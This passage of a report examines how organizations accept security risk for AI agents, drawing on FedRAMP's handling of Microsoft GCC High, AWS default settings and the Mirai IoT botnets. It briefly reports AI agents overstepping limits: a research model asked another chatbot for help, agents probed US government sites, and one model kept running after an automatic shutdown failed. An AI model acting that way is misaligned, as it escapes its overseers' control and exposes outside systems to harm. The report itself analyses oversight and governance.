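The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, arguing that organizations were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint about misbehaving models in July 2026. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, though he praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards and for publishing the details. Neither writer measured whether organizations' standards had slipped.

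There is some evidence that organizations do not always become used to misbehavior by AI agents. Anthropic suspended web access after incidents that it considered minor, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for several days because a research model had asked a chatbot for help. An organization that had become used to such behavior would have recorded the incidents and carried on. But unlike a typical purchasing department, both companies were under intense public scrutiny by then.

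The comparison with NASA is also imperfect. Shuttle engineers departed from a written requirement, but agents have no agreed standard, so drift is visible only if a company has written down its own limits. Relaxing a limit can also be sensible. Newer models are harder to hijack, and Anthropic made automated checks the default in its coding agent only after comparing them with more than a thousand human testers, a comparison that could have favored the humans. For any limit it relaxes, a company can ask what result would have led it to keep that limit. If nobody can name one, the company is probably drifting.

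With the payment agent, this might start one Friday when the clerk who compares payments with orders is ill. The check happens the following week, and there is no fraud. By spring, the company is checking every second Friday. Since the payment software allows $20,000 a week to each supplier, a criminal could now take $40,000 before anyone looked. The residual risk has doubled, and nobody has approved the increase. Under the written record, the first missed check should have ended the acceptance, but a manager who enforced that would have seemed absurdly strict.

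An auditor can look for drift by comparing several renewals. Warning signs include renewals that cite the same old red-team report, limits that rise shortly after the agent has exceeded them, alerts that staff have relabeled as normal, and repair dates that keep getting pushed back. One delay may be bad luck, but after the third or fourth, the company has in effect accepted the weakness indefinitely and should move it to the list of weaknesses with no known fix.

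In the Enterprise Management Associates survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least access necessary. We would expect this gap from normalized deviance, but it could equally come from companies that never restricted their agents. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

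### Who may stop the agent

Many more people should be able to stop an agent than to approve it. The duty manager, the security team and the clerk who checks payments should all be able to switch off the payment agent without asking Ruth Adler, who may be unreachable. Only she, or someone with the same authority, should be able to restart it.

Wide authority to stop the agent will produce some false alarms, but they usually cost little. The narrowed agent saves $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. If stopping it for a day would prevent a $20,000 theft, the stop is worthwhile whenever the chance that a theft is under way exceeds 10%. Managers should therefore expect most stops to be unnecessary, and should tell staff so beforehand, because employees are unlikely to raise an alarm if a clerk has gotten into trouble for a false one.

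Besides revoking the agent's keys, someone has to hold any payments that haven't left the bank and save the logs before they expire. Departments that use the agent's output need to know it has stopped, or they may keep using outdated figures. The monthly practice should cover these steps too, since OpenAI had an automatic shutdown that didn't work when it was needed.

Limits on losses are useful here because they still work if the shutdown fails. At a rate of 80 payments per eight-hour day, the agent could make 25 payments in the two and a half hours that OpenAI's model kept running, for a total of $125,000 at $5,000 each. The weekly supplier limit would cap the losses to a criminal with one approved supplier at $20,000 a week, however slowly the staff reacted.

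### Working without the agent

A company that can't work without the agent will be reluctant to stop it. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to process an invoice by hand, the agent's 80 payments a day amount to 20 hours of work, or two and a half full-time clerks. A company that has kept only one clerk can process 32 invoices a day, so ten working days after stopping the agent it would have 480 unpaid invoices.

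Most companies won't pay two and a half people to wait for an emergency. Instead, they can decide in advance which payments come first, such as those to small suppliers or those with late fees, and which can wait a month. They can train people in other departments to help. Or they can withdraw only part of the agent's authority, so that it prepares payments and staff release them. This keeps most of the savings, but it is safe only if investigators know that the attacker or fault can't affect the payments the agent prepares, and the agent should stay off if they don't know.

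If a model update caused the problem, the company can also return to the previous model, provided the vendor still offers it. Doing so brings back the old model's weaknesses, which attackers have had longer to study.

### What evidence allows a restart

Once an agent has been stopped and work starts to build up, almost everyone will want it back, so the company should agree on the conditions for a restart before it has to stop the agent. When OpenAI announced that it was pausing model training, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). TechSpot reports more specific conditions, which are better because confidence is hard for an outsider to check. OpenAI had to validate its fixes and do more adversarial testing, and it would start a new training run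 instead of resuming the one for the model involved.

For the payment agent, investigators should first explain what went wrong and show that the same attack and variations of it now fail. Someone who didn't build the fix should test both the fix and the shutdown. The company also needs to search for earlier cases of the same failure. Anthropic's missed January incident is a good reason to search more widely than seems necessary and to have a second team choose which records to include.

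Sometimes nobody can find the cause of an incident, because the logs are incomplete or the model's behavior doesn't recur. Waiting for an explanation could keep the agent off forever. The signer can approve a restart with narrower permissions, as long as the company could bear the loss if the same incident happened again the next day. Approving the restart means accepting a different risk, so it needs a new record and signature.

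Even good evidence for a restart will be incomplete. KSL reports that on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A determined tester can usually find something, so this doesn't show that the restart was wrong. But a company with time to bring in outside testers should do so before the restart, when their findings can still affect the decision. It should also accept the risk for only a short term at first, perhaps 30 days, and watch the agent more closely than before.

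A company that decides not to restart an agent still has to dismantle it. Mascellino reports that respondents to the Enterprise Management Associates survey had indefinitely paused or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these had credentials and access to live systems but were never cleaned up. An abandoned agent saves no money and nobody reads its logs, but an attacker who finds its keys can still use them. The risk owner should stay responsible until someone has deleted the accounts, revoked the keys and confirmed that they no longer work.

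## How the US government accepted the risks of cloud computing

The US government has deployed a technology ahead of security standards before, with cloud computing. Around 2010, federal agencies began moving email, files and databases from their own machines to cloud services, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The agencies gave up control of the hardware and had no shared way to judge whether a provider was secure. Auditors and journalists have since documented how officials accepted the remaining risk and what happened over the next 15 years, which nobody can yet do for AI agents.

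### One assessment for many agencies

At first, each agency vetted cloud services separately. Agencies that wanted the same service might each request the same documents, and they sometimes interpreted the federal requirements differently. In December 2010, OMB began requiring agencies to move to the cloud when feasible. The 2011 "Cloud First" policy applied "whenever a secure, reliable, cost-effective" option existed, according to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica. That year OMB also created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, to assess a service once so that many agencies could reuse the result.

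Agencies therefore had orders to move to the cloud before they had a common way to assess cloud services. FedRAMP began operating in June 2012, and agencies had until June 2014 to bring the services they already used into compliance, according to *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route to authorization, which begins when an agency agrees to sponsor a service it wants to use. The provider hires an accredited assessor to test its controls, and the two prepare the authorization package. The agency reviews the package and, if satisfied, grants its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff at the General Services Administration (GSA) then review the package and list the service as authorized. For most of the program's history, a provider could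 instead apply to a board of chief information officers from three departments, which did its own in-depth review.

A second agency can reuse the package, but its own authorizing official still has to accept the risk. The risk differs because one agency may use a storage service for public brochures and another for witness statements, and each chooses its own settings. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people", in government and outside it, mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a risk acceptance that covered every agency.

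The provider chooses and pays the assessor. This spares taxpayers the cost, but an assessor who reports too many problems may lose a client. FedRAMP can discipline assessors or withdraw their accreditation, and GSA told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional expectations. But FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about anything they were unwilling to put in their official reports, which suggests it did not fully trust those reports.

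### GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Office services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department sponsored it, though some officials there worried about who might see court and law enforcement records. The department allowed only US citizens to help run its systems unless it granted a waiver, and its technical staff thought GCC High could meet this requirement. After an outside assessment and the department's own evaluation, Deputy Chief Information Officer Melinda Rogers approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department.

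Her approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process". Other agencies could use it while FedRAMP's review continued, and several did over the next few years.

FedRAMP's reviewers received the package that April. They wanted diagrams showing how data travels between Microsoft's servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it, because an intruder can read anything that travels unencrypted. Microsoft said drawing these for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happened. FedRAMP supplied a template and held more meetings, and Microsoft gave more partial answers. A former reviewer told ProPublica that the team never got past Exchange.

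According to a former reviewer, the service's assessor, Coalfire, and its successor, Kratos, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos still recommended the service in its official assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put the firm on a corrective action plan. Kratos disputed this.

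In the summer of 2023, Chinese government hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. FedRAMP had authorized GCC, and the White House wanted an explanation. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Over three and a half years, his staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review. That is about 12 weeks of work for one person, so most of the delay was waiting.

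Microsoft turned to the Justice Department for help. At a meeting in December 2023, Rogers, who was by then chief information officer, sat beside Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should simply accept what the department and the assessor had found. Rogers had reasons of her own to want the authorization. Without it, she would take the blame for any serious breach, and her department couldn't easily stop using a product that it had installed everywhere. (Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says this had no connection with her decisions about GCC High.)

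By 2024, other agencies had taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft had also sold the service to defense contractors such as Boeing, which could use only cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards. Some contractors feared losing their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review that summer with a different team, which looked at other evidence instead of the diagrams. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" and noted that refusing authorization "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". On December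 26, 2024, FedRAMP authorized the service, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

Justice officials learned of one of these risks the following year from an earlier ProPublica story, which reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The security plan that Microsoft had given the department didn't mention foreign engineers, although the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

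### How Microsoft and GSA defend themselves

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and fixed problems where possible. Bergin called the requests for diagrams a "rock fetching exercise", in which Microsoft kept bringing rocks and FedRAMP kept asking for a different one. "There was always something missing because there was no standard," he said.

This complaint is reasonable, since a reviewer who never says what would be enough can reject anything. But FedRAMP had provided a template, and its reviewers say that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. The lack of a drawing standard may explain much of the delay, but it doesn't explain the second team's conclusion, because that team dropped the demand for diagrams and still lacked confidence in the service. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. Microsoft says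 it never received the team's feedback.

People who had worked on Microsoft's cloud said its engineers had trouble mapping the system because the company had built it on decades-old software. If so, Microsoft may have been sincere in saying the diagrams were too hard to draw. That difficulty should have worried the reviewers more than a refusal to draw them, because engineers can't easily check the encryption on a path they can't trace.

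GSA points to significant reforms since 2020. It also defines FedRAMP's role narrowly, as "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide. Under the 2024 White House memorandum on FedRAMP, the program was also supposed to have the expertise to validate providers' claims. GCC High seems to fail even GSA's narrower test, because the second team wrote that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation made it harder for agencies to make informed decisions about risk. GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about the case.

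Much of this account comes from former reviewers, some of them anonymous, who had fought with Microsoft for years. But ProPublica also obtained emails, minutes and the final summary, and Bergin confirmed parts of the story. ProPublica describes no break-in through the gaps that worried the reviewers. The Justice Department considered GCC High an improvement on the government's old data centers. If the department was right, it may have lowered its risk by adopting a service that nobody could fully assess, though neither side has published a comparison.

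### What FedRAMP achieved

FedRAMP got agencies to share assessments. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorizations through the program in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The program had only 300 authorized services in April 2023, so if each needed one original authorization, nearly 1,200 of the 1,478 reused earlier work. Nearly all of the agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, so reuse probably saved a lot of money, though GAO found the cost data too inconsistent to say how much. Almost half of the agencies told GAO in 2019 that the program had made their data more secure.

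FedRAMP authorization was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) said it had been "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when a final authorization took more than a year and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. It then completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 and cleared its backlog. By July 2026, about 660 services were in the program, judging by a FedRAMP (2026) notice on how many had answered a test message.

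The program did this with a smaller staff. ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and people who had worked there called it little more than a rubber stamp. If each of the 144 services took the 480 hours spent on GCC High, which was unusually complicated, the reviews would take about 69,000 hours, and two dozen people work fewer than 50,000 hours in a year. FedRAMP's reviewers must therefore review most services much more briefly and rely more on automation, the assessors or the providers' own claims.

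Agencies also used cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorized. In 2019, GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies sometimes did this. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used a combined 157. OMB had made FedRAMP mandatory but didn't effectively check whether agencies complied. Nine agencies still reported using unauthorized services in late 2022.

### Sign-off, evidence and dependence

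The government's experience with cloud computing suggests that when agencies reuse an assessment, many officials can approve a system that has had very little scrutiny, and each can point to someone else who checked it. Other agencies relied on the Justice Department's approval of Microsoft's GCC High. The department had done its own evaluation and also had an assessor's report, and Microsoft wanted FedRAMP to rely on both. If ProPublica's source is right, the assessors had privately admitted that they couldn't see enough of the system.

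In its cover report, FedRAMP told agencies to review the GCC High package carefully themselves, but many probably can't. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three. At the Small Business Administration, nobody had signed the security plan for one system. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, but GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. An official who reuses another organization's approval of an AI agent should therefore write down which evidence they checked themselves and which they took on trust. If every official who approved the agent took the same test result on trust, somebody needs to repeat the test.

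FedRAMP's main mistake in handling evidence was to treat missing information as a reason to keep waiting. After a year without the diagrams, the reviewers already knew that Microsoft either couldn't or wouldn't show how it protected the data. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by agreeing at the start on an example of an acceptable document and a deadline for receiving it, and by treating a missed deadline as a failed test. This matters even more for AI agents, because vendors can truthfully say that no standard exists for most of what a buyer might ask.

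What assessors said through the private channel reached FedRAMP's reviewers, but officials at other agencies who were deciding whether to buy GCC High saw only the official assessment. A company that hires an outside red team to test an agent should pay the testers itself if it can, and ask them to list in the report anything they couldn't examine.

The evidence about GCC High hardly improved between 2020 and 2024, but refusing to authorize it became much more disruptive, because every new user would have had to move its email and files elsewhere. FedRAMP contributed to this lock-in by letting agencies use services that were still under review. Microsoft had some reason to finish the review, since Bergin complained that the delay was hurting sales, but it could keep selling GCC High in the meantime, which weakened FedRAMP's only real threat.

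By December 2024, authorization may have been the least bad choice. Agencies would probably have kept using GCC High after a refusal, at least for a while, and the conditions of authorization gave FedRAMP some continuing oversight. FedRAMP had a better opportunity in 2020, when few agencies would have had to leave. It could have limited use to the Justice Department until the review was over, or allowed other agencies to use GCC High only if they had a tested plan for leaving. An organization that tries out an AI agent before its review is complete can set the same limits.

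Agencies can also keep depending on unauthorized services many years after the deadline for dealing with them. When GAO asked the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs why they used unauthorized services, one reason they gave was that some had been in use before FedRAMP existed. OMB's deadline for dealing with those services had passed in 2014.

### The redesign and its treatment of AI

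In March 2025, GSA announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x. Providers set up their systems to produce continuous evidence of their security that software can check, instead of writing hundreds of pages about it. FedRAMP tested the idea in two pilots. It received 26 complete submissions for the first, at the lowest security level (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*), and 14 for the second, at the middle level. The new rules took effect in July 2026, and full applications at both levels opened on August 31, as FedRAMP had promised in *Propelling Change* (2026). The old process closes to new applicants in June 2027.

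Services at the highest level, such as GCC High, can't use the new process yet. FedRAMP (2026) didn't publish proposed requirements for a pilot at that level until October.

The new rules make it clearer who accepts the risk. FedRAMP has renamed the "FedRAMP authorization" a "FedRAMP Certification" so that nobody confuses it with an agency's own authorization. It has also replaced the list of weaknesses and repair dates with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses", because providers had mostly used the old list to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. Officials can now see which weaknesses a provider doesn't intend to fix soon, but they no longer have promised repair dates to hold the provider to.

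Agencies will have to make more judgments themselves. FedRAMP now expects government-grade encryption only for sensitive data, and asks providers to document where they use it so that agencies can decide whether it suits their purpose. Providers also choose many of their own targets, such as how often to run a check. When FedRAMP set a minimum of once every 30 days, it found that nearly every provider made that the goal, even if the provider checked its commercial product more often. Providers now have to report a security incident only if it affects, or is "likely" to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. Previously, they had to report a "potential" loss as well, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

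Agencies have limited freedom to add their own security requirements. A draft of the rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May barred them from doing so for a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. This protects providers from 24 different sets of demands, which was the program's original purpose. But it could make an official reluctant to ask for a safeguard that would reduce a risk the official is responsible for. The official can still ask questions or decline to use the service.

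FedRAMP now requires cloud providers to answer regular test messages, a useful check that takes little effort. FedRAMP (2026) admits that emergency security messages failed to reach providers in 2025 because nobody was monitoring the inboxes. When ten services didn't answer a test in July 2026, FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications. A company could test its agent vendors' emergency contacts in the same way. However, FedRAMP also stopped publishing figures on reuse in July 2026, so outsiders can no longer easily see how many agencies depend on a service.

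In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services designed for routine use by federal workers. Among other criteria, a provider must keep customers' data separate, either show demand from at least five major agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT received priority that September. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, followed in November (Nazzaro, 2025).

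Perplexity's service was certified at the lowest level by February 2026, and a few months later FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing showed one agency authorization and no reuse. On October 29, the service became the first of any kind to earn a full 20x certification at the middle level (Fitzgerald, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x*). This order of events is much better than GCC High's, because FedRAMP could have refused Perplexity without disrupting many agencies. Refusing products that qualify because five agencies already want them may be harder.

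Like vendors' other certificates, a FedRAMP certification provides little information about an agent that an agency builds on the certified service, so the agency still has to assess the tools and permissions it adds.

### A default setting that outlived its fix

Cloud customers also accepted risks without anyone formally approving them, by keeping default settings. For example, software on the virtual servers that Amazon rents out often needs credentials to open files or databases elsewhere in the customer's account. It gets them from the instance metadata service, at an address that only the server itself can reach. The first version of this service answered any simple web request, so an attacker who could trick a website on the server into fetching an address of the attacker's choice could get the credentials. A hacker used this method against the bank Capital One in 2019 and obtained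 data on about 100 million Americans.

Amazon released a safer second version that November. It requires software to get a temporary token first, using a type of request that an attacker usually can't make a website send. But Amazon left the first version on so that customers' existing programs would keep working, and customers had to turn it off themselves on each server.

Most took years to do so. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security tools, measures this among thousands of its customers. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* reports that only 21% of their Amazon servers required the safer version in 2023. The share rose to 32% in 2024 and to about half in 2025, according to Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*. About half of the servers would therefore still answer the old kind of request six years after the fix. Companies that pay for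 monitoring may well be more careful than average, so the share of exposed servers among all Amazon customers may have been higher.

Old servers were the main problem. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required the safer version, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Over the past two weeks, 70% of all servers had used only the safer version, but just 32% required it, so the owners of at least 38% could probably have turned off the old version without noticing any difference. Microsoft's and Google's customers never had to make this choice because both companies enforce similar protections by default.

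A better default doesn't help much if it covers only new systems. In April 2023, after years of leaks from storage folders that customers had exposed by mistake, Amazon began blocking public access to new folders by default, but it didn't change existing ones. The share of folders open to the public was 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% a year later. A customer who accepted the old default in 2018 still has it unless someone has since changed it, so a company should check default settings whenever it renews its acceptance of a risk.

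Something similar is now happening with AI services. Microsoft's cloud AI services come with long-lived access keys by default. Customers can use safer, short-lived credentials instead, but Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organizations using these services had left the default keys in place. Similar keys tend to accumulate as they age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Amazon user accounts with keys more than three years old rose from 20% to 30%.

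## Connected devices sold before security rules existed

Makers sold internet-connected security cameras, video recorders and home routers by the million before a widely accepted security standard for them existed. These devices are small computers, part of what engineers call the Internet of Things. Amazon's cloud customers could turn off the old default, but many people who bought an internet-connected camera in 2015 had no such choice, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted the risk. Officials could refuse a cloud service, but most of these devices went straight from shops to homes without that check.

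### Why makers shipped insecure devices

A company that makes a million cameras can load the same software onto all of them, including the same default username and password. To give each camera its own password, it has to print a million different labels and match each to the right camera. If that costs 25 cents a camera, skipping it saves $250,000. Updates cost more, because engineers have to keep working on a product that earns nothing after the sale.

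Buyers couldn't reward a maker for spending money on security, because a safer camera costs more but looks the same on the shelf. Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, so sellers stop offering them.

Many companies sold the same hardware under different labels, so brand names were little help in identifying vulnerable devices. The security firm Pen Test Partners found that rebadging was especially common among video recorders. Another firm, Flashpoint, traced one common factory login to a single manufacturer whose equipment was inside many kinds of recorders, according to Security Affairs' *More than 500,000 IoT devices potentially recruitable in the Mirai Botnet*. On some of these recorders the login was built into the software, so it kept working even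 after the owner changed the password on the settings page.

The owner of a hijacked camera often lost nothing, because the camera kept working while it attacked a stranger's website. The maker, the shop and the owner had each made a reasonable sale or purchase, and none of them had considered the risk to the website. When an official approves an AI agent to handle benefits applications, other people also bear the risk, but applicants can at least find out who accepted it on their behalf.

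### The Mirai attacks of 2016

In September 2016, criminals used hundreds of thousands of these devices to carry out some of the largest distributed denial-of-service attacks recorded up to then. In such an attack, many machines send a target so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. The criminals had infected the devices with a program called Mirai, which joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person can command.

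Mirai spread by guessing logins, so it didn't need a sophisticated flaw. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that still offered an old remote-login service. It then tried ten logins from a list of 62 common or factory-set ones. If one worked, a separate server installed Mirai on the new device. Restarting the device removed the infection but left the password unchanged, so Mirai could infect it again.

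Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the Mirai outbreak for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses that had little reason to receive traffic, and recognized Mirai by a quirk in its messages. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The botnet later held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, briefly reached 600,000 in late November, and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The researchers saw Mirai's messages from 55 million addresses in all, but because internet providers keep reassigning addresses, they measured the botnet's size by counting the devices active at the start of each hour.

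One early target was the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. The attack on September 21 reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks on his site since 2012. If 200,000 devices took part, each had to send only about three megabits per second, less than it takes to stream a high-definition film.

On October 21, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that translated website names into the numerical addresses browsers need to find them. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues think, based on the other targets that day, that the attacker was probably after gaming services such as PlayStation and disrupted the rest by accident. About 71% of the machines in a sample from the Dyn attack matched known Mirai infections, so the attack may also have used machines outside the botnet.

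The people exposed to the attacks mostly lived far from the devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infections at the time of the attack on Krebs, while about half of the targets were in the United States. An American regulator could have done little about cameras in Bogotá. But the researchers also found that the mix of infected devices depended heavily on the design decisions of a handful of manufacturers, so better decisions at a few companies would have protected people in many countries. (They could identify the device behind fewer than a third of the responses they collected, so their list of manufacturers is incomplete.)

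The botnet shrank partly because companies other than the device owners acted. The November peak came from a variant that exploited a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers and caused an outage at the German phone company Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers automatically and did so quickly. By December 10, European networks that had suddenly appeared among the most infected had dropped back. In Colombia, infections on Telefónica's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the company had intervened. Nobody knows how many of those devices still had the old password. If Telefónica only blocked the traffic, this was a compensating control, and the devices remained as weak as before.

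### Rules that arrived after the devices

The main rules arrived between four and eleven years after Mirai, and they do little about devices that people already owned.

| Rule | When it applies | Who has to follow it | Effect on devices already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Published June 2020 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | None |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act | Ban in force since December 2022 | Federal agencies | Ban applies if a contract review finds a problem |
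| UK product security regime | Since April 29, 2024 | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer devices | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most duties from December 11, 2027 | Mainly makers of connected hardware and software | Reporting only, unless someone substantially modifies the product |

ETSI, which later wrote the European baseline for AI security, based EN 303 645 on a 2018 British code of practice. The standard's first three requirements are that devices have no universal default passwords, that makers give researchers a way to report flaws, and that they keep the software updated. Other provisions include how a device stores its keys and whether owners can easily delete their data. A laboratory can test a camera against these requirements, so shops and large buyers can judge its security by criteria that nobody had in 2015.

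The UK turned part of the list into law. A maker can't use a universal or easily guessed default password, must publish a contact for reporting flaws, and must say how long it will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one, though buyers can now compare the periods makers promise.

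The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. From December 2027, makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. EU rules for radio equipment have imposed some security requirements on new wireless devices since August 2025. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act in July, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but regulators will probably rely on it.

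The first duties under the Act concern reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. When a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send an initial assessment. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. After a severe security incident, the same two early deadlines apply, and the final report is due a month after the initial assessment.

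The Act only partly covers old devices. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty applies no matter when the product was sold, even if the maker has stopped supporting it. But makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, and the duty to handle vulnerabilities generally doesn't extend to products sold before December 2027. A company that learns today that criminals are exploiting its 2015 camera has one day to tell the authorities, but the Act doesn't require it to repair the camera. The 14-day deadline starts when a fix is available, and an abandoned product may never get one.

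### The US purchasing ban and its missing waivers

The United States used the government's buying power instead of regulating manufacturers. The *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* bars a federal agency from buying or using a connected device if the agency's chief information officer finds, during a contract review, that the device prevents compliance with NIST's standards and guidelines. The ban also covers small purchases, but because it depends on a contract review, it may never apply to a camera that an agency bought outright in 2016.

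The agency's head can waive the ban if the chief information officer determines that the device is necessary for national security or for research, or that the agency has secured it by "alternative and effective methods". These methods are compensating controls, such as putting an old camera on a separate network. OMB limits each waiver to two years and requires the agency to record which devices the waiver covers and why. This is a good way to accept risk because a senior official approves the waiver, the reason is recorded, and the waiver expires.

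Agencies have hardly used the waiver process. Six agencies reported waivers between June 2023 and June 2024, and GAO's *Internet of Things* (2024) found that none of the six met the requirements. Four had reported waivers by mistake. The Agriculture Department had made its decision under NIST's guidance instead of the Act's process. The Department of Health and Human Services had not described the devices, cited its legal authority or produced a signed memo. OMB hadn't checked any of this before it told Congress that four agencies had waivers. In June 2026, Health and Human Services officials told GAO that they had rescinded theirs because the devices were no longer in use.

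Agencies have also had trouble finding their devices. In 2023, OMB found that few agency policies for buying them met NIST's guidelines, according to Nextgov's *‘Relatively few’ agency policies met standards for IoT security, OMB reports* (2024). It then gave agencies until September 2024 to inventory their devices. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that two years after that deadline, 15 of 22 civilian agencies had an inventory, 11 were maintaining it and 10 had recorded all the required details. Only seven had done all three. Agencies blamed technical problems, a lack of resources and competing priorities, and OMB had issued no updated guidance for fiscal year 2026. One agency had more than 160,000 connected devices in a single system.

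No agency reported a waiver in 2026, but seven had no inventory and so couldn't know whether all their devices complied. As with the waivers for high-impact AI, a low number is weak evidence of compliance. The Agriculture Department's mistake suggests that some officials may also be avoiding the waiver process. NIST's guidance lets an organization accept a risk that it can't reduce to a tolerable level, but the Act doesn't allow a waiver just because an agency is willing to live with the risk. An official with an old but useful device may therefore prefer to accept the risk informally, or not to ask whether the device complies.

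Searching seems to help. The Defense and Energy departments looked for a different class of prohibited equipment and found only small amounts, MeriTalk reported in May 2026. The Defense Department found three cases connected to its networks and blocked outside access to them while it worked on removing them.

### Whether the old devices are still dangerous

Device botnets have grown much larger since Mirai. In March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four of them, named Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reports that the four had infected more than three million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States, and that some attacks had hit Defense Department websites. The largest attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the 2016 attack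 on Krebs. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* reports that Aisuru's customers alone had issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

These figures don't show that the insecure devices of 2016 are still being used in attacks, mainly because none of the totals separates a camera sold in 2014 from one sold in 2024. Only the older camera could be a lasting exposure, meaning a weakness from early deployments that persists after a standard or a fix is available. The newer one shows that makers still sell insecure products, which is a failure of the new rules or of their enforcement. The totals are also hard to compare, because the three million may include every device the botnets ever infected, while Mirai's 600,000 were all active at once. The internet company Akamai, which helped with the takedown, estimated Aisuru and Kimwolf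 at one to four million devices.

Much of the growth probably came from newer products, which an update policy for 2016 cameras would not have protected. Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and its operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, which could reach devices that a home router would normally protect, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). CyberScoop describes Kimwolf as an Android variant that spread through residential proxy networks, services that route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Many of the devices it infected were cheap Android television boxes, often with no login protection. The FBI had warned in June 2025 that some of these boxes came with malicious software already installed.

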